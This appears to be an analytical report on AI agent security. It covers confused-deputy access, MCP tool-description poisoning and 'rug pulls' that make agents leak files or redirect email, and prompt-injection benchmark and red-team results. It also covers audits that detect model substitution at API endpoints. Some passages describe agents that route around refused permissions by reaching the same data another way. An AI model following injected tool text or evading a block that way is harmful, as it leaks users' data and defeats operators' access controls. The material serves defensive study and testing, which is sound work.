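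At the shop, the customer who writes a ticket takes the place of the user, and the agent takes the place of the compiler. In the Harbor exercise, the internal interface takes the hotel's identifier from the ticket, but the identifier is optional, a leftover from an administrator's dashboard. A call without it returns results for every hotel. In Goel's example, which requires no injected text, an employee who has no access to a code repository asks the company's agent about it, and the agent answers using its own company-wide credentials.

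Tymshare's staff first added a command for switching between the compiler's two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, each ticket at the shop would come with a reference to its author's record, and the program would give the model no other way to name a record. An injected request for someone else's address would fail because the agent would have no reference to that person's record. Goel recommends a token that carries only the rights of the person who made the request, which provides part of the same protection.

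Capabilities would limit which records a confused model can reach, but the model could still mix up the records it is allowed to use. Some tasks need several customers' records at once, such as checking whether five accounts share a stolen card. The agent would then hold five references, and the model choosing among them would still read instructions and data in a single sequence.

Tool servers can become confused deputies too. An MCP server often sits between an agent and another company's service, and a poorly implemented one may accept a token meant for a different service and forward it unchanged. The receiving service may then treat the token as already checked when it wasn't, and may log the request under the wrong source. MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough.

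### When access expires or becomes too narrow

Too little access causes different problems (last row of the table), which the research covers less. Goel cites earlier work that treats both missing and excessive tools and permissions as risks, and notes that narrow tokens can complicate an agent's workflows.

Ordinary maintenance can leave an agent with less access than was approved. Since July 2026, MCP has tied a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, the system that hands out tokens. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to register again if a service moves to a different authorization server. The rule helps keep credentials from reaching the wrong system, but an unattended agent may lose access when a supplier makes such a move, unless the agent's software handles the new registration.

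An agent's response to a failed tool call depends on how the tool reports the error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends passing the error message to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. For example, if a shopping basket has expired, the server should report that, and the model can create a new one. This works well for a mistyped date, but when a call fails because permission was refused, a security reviewer would want to prevent the agent from trying another way.

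*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) lists working around a block among the ways an agent can become an "inadvertent adversary". A blocked agent may retry with a different approach, reach the same data through another path, or use a powerful tool where a weaker one would do. Each call is well formed and within the agent's permissions. The paper describes this behaviour as a type of risk but does not report how often it happens.

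If the database token expires on a Friday night, the shop's agent might stop working, and somebody would notice the ticket queue by Saturday morning. Or the agent might start taking addresses from the returns team's export, which is a day old and contains every customer who sent something back. It would keep closing tickets, so nobody would learn that the token had expired or that the agent was using a source no one had approved for support.

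Too little access can also lead to too much later. If a token problem takes an agent offline for a weekend, its manager has good reason to ask for a token that won't fail the same way again. The MCP guidance lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a common mistake.

### How tools join an agent at run time

Connecting two business systems used to require an engineer to read the documentation, review the security and write the connecting code. Errico and colleagues argue that MCP removes this step, because users can connect servers themselves and let the agent work out how to combine them. Their example is a product manager who links an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and the customer support system, all for ordinary daily work.

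Users have little information to help them choose a server. When Errico and colleagues wrote, the MCP registry required publishers to prove they owned a code repository or web domain, but it did not require a code review or malware scan. Slack had no official server, but two unofficial packages with almost identical names were available, and users could mistake either for the company's own. The protocol is also widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, although one developer or automated build can account for many downloads.

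The list of tools can also grow without anyone at the shop connecting anything. Under the July 2026 specification, a server's list may change over time, and the server can limit it to the tools that the scopes of the caller's token permit. Adding scopes to the token can therefore lengthen the list, so credential drift can directly cause tool sprawl.

An operator may not learn of a change to a server's tool list. A server that supports change notices should send one but doesn't have to, and only subscribed clients receive it. The notice doesn't include what changed. In the specification's message flow, the client then fetches the new list, and any approval step in between is up to the application. Each list also comes with a period during which the client may reuse its copy. The specification's example is 300,000 milliseconds, so a client that follows it could pick up a new tool within about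 five minutes.

The program puts each tool's description into the same sequence of text as the shop's standing instructions. A description is supposed to change how the agent uses its tools, which a ticket should never do. For example, a courier's description can legitimately say "Enter the tracking number without spaces", so a filter that removed every instruction from descriptions would make the tools harder to use. Servers can also attach annotations, which are labels describing how a tool behaves. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

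*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a paper about a popular family of self-hosted agents, observes that each new integration makes it harder to work out what an agent is authorised to do. Extensions in such systems inherit the privileges of the program that runs the agent, so a reviewer has to know what the whole agent can do to know what one extension can do.

Overlapping tools can lead to mistakes even if no server is malicious. Tool names have to be distinct only within a server, so the shop's knowledge base and its courier may both offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends that the client add a prefix to tell them apart, but warns against using the server's name as the prefix, because two servers may share a name. Even when the tools have different names, the model has to choose between them from short descriptions written by people who never saw each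 other's work.

Choosing the wrong tool matters most when some tools are more powerful than others. In a test by Goel, a GPT-5.1 agent had tools for reading and writing files as well as a general command line. The task needed only the file tools, but the agent used the command line in four of ten runs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and the test involved no attacker. At the shop, the equivalent mistake would be to look up one address in the returns export instead of the parcel tracker, which would put thousands of customers' details into the model's input.

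### Descriptions that change after approval

Some applications ask the user to approve a server before connecting to it. The approval covers what the server offered that day, but the application may fetch the server's tool descriptions again later. On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how a hostile server could exploit this.

In the first experiment in *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs built a tool that appeared to add two numbers but had instructions to the model hidden in its description. They connected it to Cursor, a widely used coding agent. When a user asked for a sum, the agent read private files on the user's computer, including credentials for other services, and passed their contents to the tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the part of the input that contained the files' contents.

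In the second experiment, a trusted server provided a tool for sending email, and a hostile server provided another fake calculator. The calculator's description changed how the agent used the email tool, and the agent sent the user's messages to the attacker's address even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not have to call the calculator for this to happen. The only sign of the change in the user's log was the recipient in the email call.

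When a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it, Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". Willison quoted an article by Elena Cross in which a tool looks safe on day 1 and is sending the user's API keys to an attacker by day 7. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), Invariant Labs later demonstrated a rug pull that also interfered with another server. A tool that offered a random daily fact changed its description and caused the agent to leak the user's message history through a legitimate WhatsApp tool.

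These demonstrations show that the attack worked on a popular product in the spring of 2025. They do not give a success rate, and the researchers controlled both the hostile server and the test machine. Invariant Labs also had a commercial interest in these attacks, since it released a scanner for them ten days after the first notice, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). Still, the weakness follows from the design of the protocol, and the 2026 specification leaves much of the protection to applications. For example, it recommends, but does not require, that clients show users the input to a tool before sending it.

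The company proposes pinning, in which the client stores a checksum (a short code computed from the tool's description) when the tool is approved. Before using the tool, the client computes the checksum of the current description and checks that the two match. Even a corrected spelling mistake changes the checksum, so somebody has to review harmless edits too. A checksum of the description also cannot detect a change in the server's code. For example, a courier's tool could start storing every address it receives while its description stays the same.

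Honest changes can also affect when an agent uses a tool. If the courier rewrites its tool's description to make the tool sound more useful, the agent may start choosing it for tickets that the agent used to answer from the shop's own records.

### Why combinations of tools matter

An agent with access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is vulnerable to data theft. Each of the three may come with a different tool, so reviewing tools one at a time can miss the combination. Willison warned in April 2025 that MCP tools make this combination easy to assemble, and he later named it the "lethal trifecta".

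Errico and colleagues describe the same pattern across three systems. The attacker's instructions arrive through system A, the sensitive data is in system B, and the data leaves through system C. The attacker may have no access to B, and B's owner may have approved the agent's connection without knowing about A or C.

The number of such combinations is a product. If an agent has r tools that read private data, u tools that take in untrusted content and s tools that send data out, the number of ways to pick one of each is

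C = r × u × s

Suppose the shop's agent starts with two private sources, the customer database and the invoice archive, along with one tool that reads tickets and one that sends email. That gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 combinations, and a reviewer can think through both before lunch. After a year of additions, the agent has 10, 8 and 5 tools of the three kinds:

C = 10 × 8 × 5 = 400

The number of tools has risen less than sixfold, from 4 to 23, while the number of combinations has risen 200-fold. Reviewing every combination at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours. The next tool would add more work than the last one did. Another private source would create 8 × 5 = 40 new combinations, and another way to send data out would create 10 × 8 = 80. Someone who approves that tool on its own merits would see one item to review rather than 40 or 80 combinations.

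The formula assumes that each tool has a single ability, but many have more. A tool that reads and sends email has all three abilities by itself, because a mailbox contains both private letters and messages from strangers. Invariant Labs' second experiment also suggests that u is easy to underestimate. The fake calculator fetched nothing from outside, but its description brought hostile text into the model's input. Every server that the operator does not control is a possible source of untrusted content, whatever its tools do.

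C counts an attacker's opportunities but does not measure risk. Many of the 400 combinations may be useless in practice, but an attacker needs only one that works. C also does not reflect how much the agent's credentials can access. Two combinations using an account with access to every customer's record can be worse than 400 using tokens that are each limited to a single order.

The product does show which removals help most. Cutting the private sources from 10 to 5 still leaves 200 combinations, while removing all five outgoing tools leaves none. But the shop cannot reduce s to zero, because its support agent has to answer customers. Restricting replies to the ticket's author would not be enough, because the author may be the attacker. Limiting each lookup to the author's own record would help more.

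## Controlled experiments on prompt injection and large tool sets

An attacker could try to exploit any of the support agent's 400 tool combinations. To measure how often such attacks work, researchers plant hostile text in a simulated task and record what the agent does. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from how hard the testers attacked and what they counted as a success, as well as from differences between the agents.

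### Twenty agents on the same 328 cases

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 agents in July 2026, pairing each of five language models with each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the harnesses included Claude Code and OpenClaw. The team started with 76 office tasks, each with a folder of files and a document to produce. They built 328 cases from these tasks, each with one hostile text added in one place. Every agent ran every case once, for a total of 6,560 runs.

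The simulated attacker knew the task and the harness but had to write the attack text in advance and could not change it during the run. The text reached the agent through one of six entry sources, including external skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Before the runs, the team defined the signals that would make each case unsafe, such as protected data in an outgoing message. For some harms, even a blocked attempt made the case unsafe.

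By this definition, 68.0% of all runs were unsafe. Some of the safe runs prove little, however, because the agent may never have opened the file or page that contained the text. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a conditional rate:

conditional rate = U / (U + D + E)

U is the number of unsafe runs. D counts safe runs in which the agent recognised the risk and acted against it, and E counts other safe runs in which the agent's exposure to the text is confirmed in the records. The rate is U / (U + D + E) = 4,461 / (4,461 + 356 + 1,072), or 75.75%. The table gives both rates for each source, with the last column calculated from the published run counts.

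| Entry source | Cases | Conditional rate | Unsafe share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | 37 | 91.83% | 88.1% |
| External skill | 52 | 86.51% | 75.9% |
| Web page | 69 | 78.31% | 63.0% |
| User's message | 55 | 76.52% | 73.2% |
| Uploaded file | 85 | 64.50% | 59.4% |
| MCP or other tool service | 30 | 62.27% | 55.8% |

The conditional rate is above 62% for every source, but the rate across all runs is below 60% for two of them. The gap between the two rates is largest for web pages, at about 15 points.

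The same strategy can also have very different results depending on the channel that delivers it. For covert embedding, which hides an instruction within other content, the conditional rate was 98.66% through external skills and 46.53% through MCP services. The experiment does not establish why, but a plausible reason is that an agent loads a skill in order to follow it, so an extra step looks like part of the job, whereas a tool result is meant to provide information. If the shop tested its agent only with hostile tickets, it would learn little about how the agent handles a hostile skill or a false note in its memory.

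The size of this effect is uncertain because the cases also differ in their tasks and intended harms. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing cases within 32 groups that shared a task, a strategy and a harm but used different sources. Within a group, each agent's rates for the different sources were 40.63 percentage points apart on average. But the 32 groups contain only 66 cases, so nearly every comparison is between two single runs, whose rates can only be equal or 100 points apart. Two independent runs, each with a 68% chance of being unsafe, would differ about 44% of the time by chance alone (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). The difference between skills and MCP services may well be real, but measuring it would take repeated runs of matched cases.

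Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the harness. With OpenClaw as the harness, the conditional rate was 58.02% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 90.70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model's rate varied by more than 11 points across the four harnesses. Model substitution could therefore remove much of an agent's resistance to injection.

In 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs, the agent still produced the document the user had asked for, so the finished work gave little sign that anything had gone wrong.

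Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against attacks on AI agents. It built the same investment assistant in two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, with identical instructions, models and tools. It then ran nine attack scenarios on both versions, including one in which a malicious web page caused the assistant to leak a user's conversation. Most of the weaknesses did not depend on the framework. This is compatible with the differences between harnesses in *AgentS4D*, since an attack can work on two frameworks and still succeed more often on one of them. Unit 42 attributes the weaknesses to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and notes that some attacks needed no injection because the agent's own instructions were too loose.

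### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker who fails can revise the text and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, ten for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks, against attackers who did this. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

The team chose an attack suited to each defence. In one method, a language model proposed variations on earlier attempts, and a program kept those that scored best. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

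Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these defences, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, had success rates as low as 1%. The adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on known attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that screen text separately from the model failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

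The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the injected text. Attackers succeeded in 76% of attempts when they knew nothing about this check and in 95% when they knew exactly how it worked.

A fixed set of attacks makes a defence look safer than it is because it measures an average. Let s(a) be the chance that text a succeeds against a given defence. A test with n stored texts estimates

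fixed-set rate = [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)] / n

while an attacker who can search is interested in the largest s(a) among all the texts they could write. Suppose a filter at the shop blocks 999 of 1,000 stored attacks. Its measured rate is 0.1%, but someone who finds the remaining text can send it every day and succeed every time. The designers may also have used similar attacks to build the filter, in which case the test mostly checks whether the filter remembers them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

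The success rates reported by Nasr and colleagues depend on generous assumptions about the attacker. They did not try to limit computing costs, and their attacking program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt against a filter. A stranger who sends a ticket to the shop would not see that score. The experiments show that the defences can be broken, but not that ordinary criminals would break them nine times out of ten. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

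The models in those tests are now old. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of newer models at Google DeepMind. They report that the older stored attacks no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025, so they built 100 new scenarios and a stronger attacker.

In these experiments, the attacker tries to make the agent perform a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of vital signs. Using a harmless call separates the ability to resist injected instructions from the ability to recognise harm, which most tests mix together. A model may refuse to delete files because it recognises the harm, even though it would have followed a harmless instruction from the same source. The attack counts as a success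 only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended arguments.

The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents test candidate texts, share notes and look at one another's best results, and they have at most 320 attempts per scenario. The most capable attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded against a copy of itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. It succeeded in 99% of scenarios against the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

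The attacker's strength made a large difference. The weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash did not succeed against Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts, so testing with only that attacker would have produced a success rate of 0%.

Argon also succeeded more often when it could save strategies that worked and reuse them in later scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, its success rate rose from 65% with no stored strategies at the start to 95% with saving and reuse.

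Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models for these tests, and the attacking agents received a score after each attempt. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left the safeguards on for the older Gemini 3.6 Flash and used a weaker attacker with 25 attempts. That attacker succeeded in 6 scenarios, while an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the safeguards contributed.

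*AgentS4D* suggests that fixed attacks can still work on good models. Its attacker could not adapt, yet most runs were unsafe. The attack texts were new, and each was written for its task. A fixed test can therefore still be hard if its attacks are new, but it will become easier once developers train against them.

### Human attackers in open competitions

In one part of their study, Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human participants. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the largest public competition devoted to indirect prompt injection. Over about three weeks, 464 people made roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded.

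The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, worked on code or operated a graphical interface. In one, an agent checks a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. To succeed, an attacker usually had to get the agent both to take a specified harmful action and to leave no sign of it in its final answer. About 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, but only 8.5% met both conditions, which was still the highest rate for any model.

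Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of participants' attempts. Over about 12,000 attempts, however, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

The team also reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one can therefore make it look safer than it is. If the shop falls back to a weaker model, an attack developed against its usual model would probably work at least as well on the replacement. One family of nearly identical attack texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

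Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages an outsider normally lacks. But they could not build up an attack over several exchanges, and the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models. Several co-authors worked for developers whose models were in the competition.

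An earlier competition on the same platform ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants used both direct chat and indirect injection, so the overall rates do not measure indirect injection alone. The security company Gray Swan, which owns the platform, has since repeated the indirect competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week competition with prizes for attacks on the agent software that companies deploy.

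### Figures for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechFeed describes this benchmark as 28 scenarios with 1,130 stored attacks, and says it replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again.

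TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for three versions of GPT-5.6. Indirect attacks had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol, written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

The Google figures below come from Kurakin and colleagues, who also cite a result of under 1% for recent Gemini models on attacks carried over from the human competition.

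| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark with stored attacks | 0.2% after 1 attempt, 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct attacks from GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% on average |
| Recent Gemini models | Attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition | Under 1% |
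| Gemini 4 Argon | Group of attacking agents, outside safeguards off | 13% within 150 attempts, 34% within 320 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the three developers. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon has rates of 0%, 13% and 34%, depending only on which model attacked it and how many attempts the attacker had. The 34% is the rate when an adaptive attacker had 320 attempts, while the 2.0% for Opus 5 is the rate for 15 attempts from a stored collection. The attackers' goals also differ. In the Google test, the attacker tries to trigger harmless tool calls, so knowing what is dangerous does not help the model resist.

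The number of attempts has a large effect on any rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, on which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate after k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The first prediction is close to the measured rate, but the second is far too high. The scenarios probably vary in difficulty, so attackers break the easy ones early and the rest resist many more attempts. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, and developers would have to publish both.

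Developers do not report prompt injection results consistently. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one published rates for up to 200 attempts, along with results with and without safeguards. Results are also hard to compare because a test of the model alone leaves out protections that its customers get. For example, when OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra is used outside the company, OpenAI monitors all its tool use for misaligned behaviour, which might also catch some actions caused by injected text.

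Comparisons over time are more reliable when a developer keeps the test the same. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is good evidence of progress against that collection of attacks, but weaker evidence of progress against new ones.

### Large tool sets

The evidence on tool sprawl is much more limited. None of these experiments keeps the task fixed while changing the number of tools, so they cannot show how much accuracy an agent loses as its tool list grows, or whether loading tools only when needed restores it.

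The experiments do show how a surplus tool can become a target. In every scenario that Kurakin and colleagues built, the agent has tools from two unrelated areas, and the user's task needs only the first while the attacker's goal needs a tool from the second. In the tutoring example, the attack depends entirely on health-tracking tools that the user's request never required. If those tools had been disconnected, no injected instruction could have called them successfully. The shop could remove the same kind of target by disconnecting the translation tool left over from its pilot.

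In some *AgentS4D* cases, the attacker controlled either a tool service's descriptions and results or a whole skill. For each of these two sources, more than half of all runs were unsafe. Every case had only one hostile source, so the experiment does not show whether an agent with 20 connected services is worse than an agent with two at recognising a hostile one.

It is easier to calculate how much tool descriptions add to the context, the text a model has to process. If each description takes 300 tokens and the program sends every description with each of the five requests needed to close a ticket, the shop's original four tools add 4 × 300 × 5 = 6,000 tokens per ticket. With 23 tools, the total is 34,500.

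Loading tools on demand could avoid most of this cost. The program might send a 15-token entry for each of the 23 tools and full descriptions for only the three that look relevant:

(23 × 15 + 3 × 300) × 5 = 6,225 tokens

These token counts are invented, and the number of tokens saved doesn't predict accuracy. The agent, or a separate search program, now has to choose the right three tools from very short entries. If it overlooks the refund tool, the ticket fails even though the tool is available.

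An experimenter could measure the effect on accuracy by running the same tickets with 4, 23 and 100 tools, counting the correct calls, and then repeating the test with tools loaded on demand. The choice of extra tools would matter as much as their number. Two tools called "search" are easier to confuse with each other than a search tool and a currency converter, so a test that adds only unrelated tools might make sprawl look harmless.

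### From a success rate to a frequency

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate covers only one of the three quantities that determine how often attacks succeed in use. If an agent reads N items a month, a share q of them contain an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability s, the expected number of successes is

N × q × s

Suppose the shop's agent reads 10,000 tickets a month and s is 2%. If one ticket in 10,000 contains an attack, the shop can expect 0.02 successes a month, or about one every four years. If one in 100 does, it can expect two a month. The laboratory result is the same in both cases, so estimating q requires other evidence, such as detections in live traffic.

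The laboratory value of s also does not carry over unchanged to the shop. The shop's attackers may be less skilled than the competition's participants and know less about its agent, which would lower the rate. But they can choose their best text and reuse it, as Argon did with its saved strategies. If they do, an average that includes clumsy attempts would understate the danger. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

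Successful attacks in a test can also differ greatly in harm. An agent that records the wrong vital signs and one that sends out a customer database each count as one success.

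## Audits of model endpoints and what providers disclose

An attack success rate measured on one model is of little use to the shop if another model answers its tickets. An endpoint's response usually includes a model name, but the endpoint's operator fills in that field. For better evidence, an outside auditor has to send requests and compare the answers with those from a source known to run the advertised model. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can use a copy on their own machine as the reference. The reference for a closed model such as Claude Opus 5 has to be the developer's official API, so an auditor can check a relay but has no independent reference for checking the developer.

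### Ways to compare an endpoint with a model

Asking a model to identify itself is easy but reveals very little. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models identified at most their family and developer. They answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity made even the family name unreliable.

A better method is to compare output distributions. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the reference, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

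MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the endpoint, and k measures how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where their tokens match. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the total is close to zero. To set a threshold, the auditor shuffles the labels "reference" and "endpoint" many times and recalculates the total each time. An original total higher than 95% of the shuffled totals counts as a difference. This procedure is called model equality testing (MET).

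MET usually needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider might notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test, RUT, that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, scores them along with the endpoint's answer, and finds where the endpoint's answer ranks. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly if the models are the same.

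Auditors use fingerprinting to try to identify which model answered. LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a vector and finds the nearest vector in a library of known models. The search returns a nearest model even if the real one is missing from the library, so the auditor also has to check how close the match is.

Some APIs return the probabilities of the tokens they output. These probabilities are more sensitive to a change in the model's weights than the text is, but they also vary a little with the hardware and software that run the model. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four returned no token probabilities and the other seven returned them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

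For agents, Wang and colleagues use tool choices. Their method, AgentProv, offers the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. Models have stable preferences in such cases, probably because of their training. A full audit covers 20 situations with 50 requests each and calculates

T = Σ ‖φ_k(reference) − φ_k(endpoint)‖², summed over situations k

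where φ_k lists how often the model chose each tool in situation k, as a share of all requests. Shuffling again shows how large T can get by chance. The method works even when the endpoint returns a bare tool call with no text, as it often would for the shop's agent.

### How many requests an audit needs

No method can detect a substitute that never answers during the audit. If an endpoint diverts a share ρ of requests at random, the chance that n requests include no diverted ones is

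(1 − ρ)ⁿ

If an endpoint diverts 10% of requests to a substitute model (ρ = 10%), an audit of 20 requests has a 12% chance of including no substituted answers (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Getting that chance below 1% takes 44 requests, or 459 if the endpoint diverts only 1% of requests.

These are minimum numbers, because they assume that the auditor always recognises a substitute's answer. If the auditor recognises each one with probability d, the chance of missing every substitution rises to (1 − ρd)ⁿ. With ρ = 10% and d = 50%, the auditor needs 90 requests instead of 44.

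False alarms further increase the number of requests an audit needs. If 1% of genuine answers look as if they came from another model, an auditor who flags an endpoint for a single such answer would wrongly flag 36% of endpoints that serve the advertised model after 44 requests (1 − 0.99⁴⁴). The auditor therefore has to count suspicious answers and set a threshold, which takes a larger sample.

The formula also assumes that each request has the same independent chance of being diverted. A relay that switches models only on busy evenings would pass every test run in the morning, so an auditor should spread the requests over different days and hours.

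Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, measured how recognition limits an audit. They mixed real answers from official endpoints with answers from cheaper models, then applied their own test, which compares accuracy on 25 difficult questions, each asked five times. The table shows how often the test detected the mixture in 1,000 simulations.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% substituted | 25% | 50% | 100% |
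|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

At 10% substitution, a sample of 125 answers has about a two-in-a-million chance of containing no substituted answers. Yet the test never detected Luna substituted for Astra at that rate, because their knowledge largely overlaps and Luna's is more recent. The figures are also optimistic, since Wu and colleagues chose their questions using the same substitute answers that went into the mixtures.

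*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* tries to estimate the share of traffic served by a substitute model. That share would be more useful to the shop than a pass or fail result, because it is the missing quantity in the formula for the overall failure rate of mixed traffic.

### Honest endpoints that look different

A test sensitive enough to detect a similar substitute model may wrongly flag an honest provider, because the provider's own settings also change the text.

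Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with five small open-weight models. They changed only the system message, using a single space, a stock line of about five tokens calling the model a helpful assistant, or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Because the weights stayed the same, any alarm was false. MET raised a false alarm in 10 of the 15 cases (67%), RUT in 8 (53%) and AgentProv in 1 (7%). In an easier experiment without added messages, all three methods had distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate false-alarm rates precisely, but the gap between MET and AgentProv is large.

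Hidden instructions appear to be common. Wang and colleagues compared token counts at 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, and found that 44% of the endpoints deviated from the model's official template. They then ran all three tests on nine endpoints. MET rejected eight, RUT seven and AgentProv two. Nobody outside the companies running these endpoints knows which verdicts were right, but an audit's result can depend more on the choice of test than on the endpoint.

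AgentProv can miss a relay that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests, which is how a relay is most likely to cheat. When Wang and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the test no longer detected the substitution once half the requests went to GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, detection failed once 40% of requests went to the full model. A relay that sent only one request in ten to the cheaper model would pass easily.

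The company TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* for small shares of substituted requests. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the endpoint. For a token with probability q, the surprise is s = −log q. The score of a whole answer is

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

where H_t is the surprise the model would expect at position t, and σ_t² is its variance. A typical answer scores near 0, while an answer from another model may contain a few words that the advertised model would almost never have chosen, which raises its score.

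An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor looks for the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at which the batch's scores add up to roughly zero. Diverted answers should still stand out after this correction. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold obtained by running the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups. For 200 short answers from one Qwen model, the threshold was seven.

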